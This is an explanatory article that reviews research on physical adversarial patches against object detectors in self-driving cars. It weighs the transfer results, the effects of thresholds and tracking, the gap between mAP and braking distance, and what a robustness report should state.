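An attacker can use a printed patch without access to the camera, but the patch has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tested this with an attack called AdvAD in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026). They trained one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together while randomly rotating, resizing and recolouring the training images. They also blanked out random parts of the patch so that its effect would not depend on one small area.

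They first added the patch digitally to the centre of each detected object. The scores below are for COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.45. SSD was the only detector they had not used to train the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| White | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 | 50.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 28.3 |

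The plain patches are a good control because they cover as much of each object as AdvAD does. SSD scored 20 points lower with AdvAD than with the white patch, so the pattern itself transferred. But these scores apply to a street where every detected object carries a patch. A real attacker might patch only one truck, and the mAP for the whole street would hardly change even if the detector missed that truck every time.

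There is much less physical evidence. The researchers photographed printed images that contained patches, then placed printed patches on vehicles outdoors and in indoor scenes with people. They also put patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They describe the physical success rates as high but show only example pictures and don't report how many attempts they made or what share succeeded. The examples show that a printed patch can work, but not how often at a given distance or speed.

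Results differ in other tests of how well patches transfer between detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that patches trained on YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30% of cases, while a YOLOv5 patch succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. Its patches were also more effective on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs with fairly simple backgrounds, than on the busier scenes in COCO.

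Poor camera conditions do not necessarily protect a detector from attack. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch designed for image classifiers reduced YOLOv8's mAP on COCO only from 36.7 to 33.4. Adding natural image noise to the patch reduced mAP to 15.9. These scores do not measure the effect of the noise without the patch.

Some physical attacks are designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there, instead of hiding real ones. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that resemble the road surface and have this effect on a driving system's detector. A car could brake hard for a nonexistent object with other traffic close behind. The attack again transferred better between detectors with the same backbone.

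### From one frame to a decision

A system in use normally acts only on boxes above a chosen confidence threshold, whereas mAP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If an attack halved the confidence of every box in every image, the ranking and the mAP would stay the same. But a pedestrian's confidence would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore the pedestrian.

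An attack that works at many thresholds is more worrying than one that barely pushes objects below a single threshold. Zhu, Ming and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, where hiding an object is hardest, CamoShift still hid more than 56% of the DroneVehicle objects from the COMO detector.

Tracking can also make up for missed detections. A tracker links boxes across video frames and usually keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it. Suppose the tracker drops a pedestrian after ten missed frames in a row, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second. If an attack hides the pedestrian in 80% of frames at random, the chance that any given ten frames are all misses is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it hides the pedestrian in 95% of frames, the chance rises to about 60%.

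Misses in real video are unlikely to be random, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A patch that works from one angle may work for a whole second and then fail as the car moves. A tracker also can't follow a pedestrian the detector has never found. Neither the AdvAD study nor RAD's experiments on single photographs measured how long a tracker would lose an object.

Other sensors may still register what the camera misses. In the CamoShift study, AdvCam, a camouflage attack designed for ordinary cameras, reduced COMO's mAP50 on DroneVehicle from 88.1 to 67.2. CamoShift, which also moved the objects in the infrared image, reduced it to 21.8. A second sensor therefore gives less protection if the detector relies on both images lining up exactly. The researchers moved the objects by editing the infrared files, which would be hard to replicate on a real vehicle with a printed patch,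 and their main text includes no physical test.

### Two detectors with the same mAP

Even a perfectly measured mAP under attack can hide the difference that matters most. Suppose a test contains 100 pedestrians, 20 of them 20 metres ahead of the car and 80 of them 60 metres ahead. Under attack, two detectors give these results:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians found | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
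| Distant pedestrians found | 40 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| All pedestrians found | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| mAP | 60 | 60 |

If neither detector reports false boxes and every correct box fits perfectly, both have perfect precision until they have found 60% of the pedestrians, so both score 60 at every IoU threshold.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres per second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes firmly, it needs about 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 60 metres away, the system has nearly three seconds, or almost 90 frames, to detect them before the car must start to react. Detector A may well find the pedestrian as the car gets closer. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the system has only about two frames, and detector B misses everyone at that distance.

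Separate scores for small, medium and large objects would reveal most of this difference, and COCO's evaluation already provides them. But size is only a rough guide to distance, so driving tests should record distance as well. A nearby child, for example, can look as small as an adult farther away.

### What a robustness report should state

To be useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector, a report on its robustness should state:

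- what the attacker can change (the image file, a printed patch or another sensor's data), by how much, and on which scale
- whether the attacker has the detector's weights, and if not, which surrogate the attack used and whether it has a similar backbone
- the scores on unaltered images and on a control of the same size with random noise or a plain patch
- how much clean accuracy the defence costs
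- whether the testers computed new attacks against the finished defence, which losses and step sizes they tried, and the worst result
- how many objects the detector missed, misnamed or misplaced at the threshold used in operation, by class and distance, and how many it invented
- how long the tracker lost an object, whether other sensors still detected it, and what the vehicle did
- the number of physical trials, with the speeds, angles, light and weather

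For a car, the main result might read: "At 30 kilometres per hour in daylight, with a printed patch on the pedestrian's coat, the car failed to brake in time in 3 of 40 approaches. With a plain patch of the same size, it braked in time in all 40." The 40 successes with the plain patch would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.
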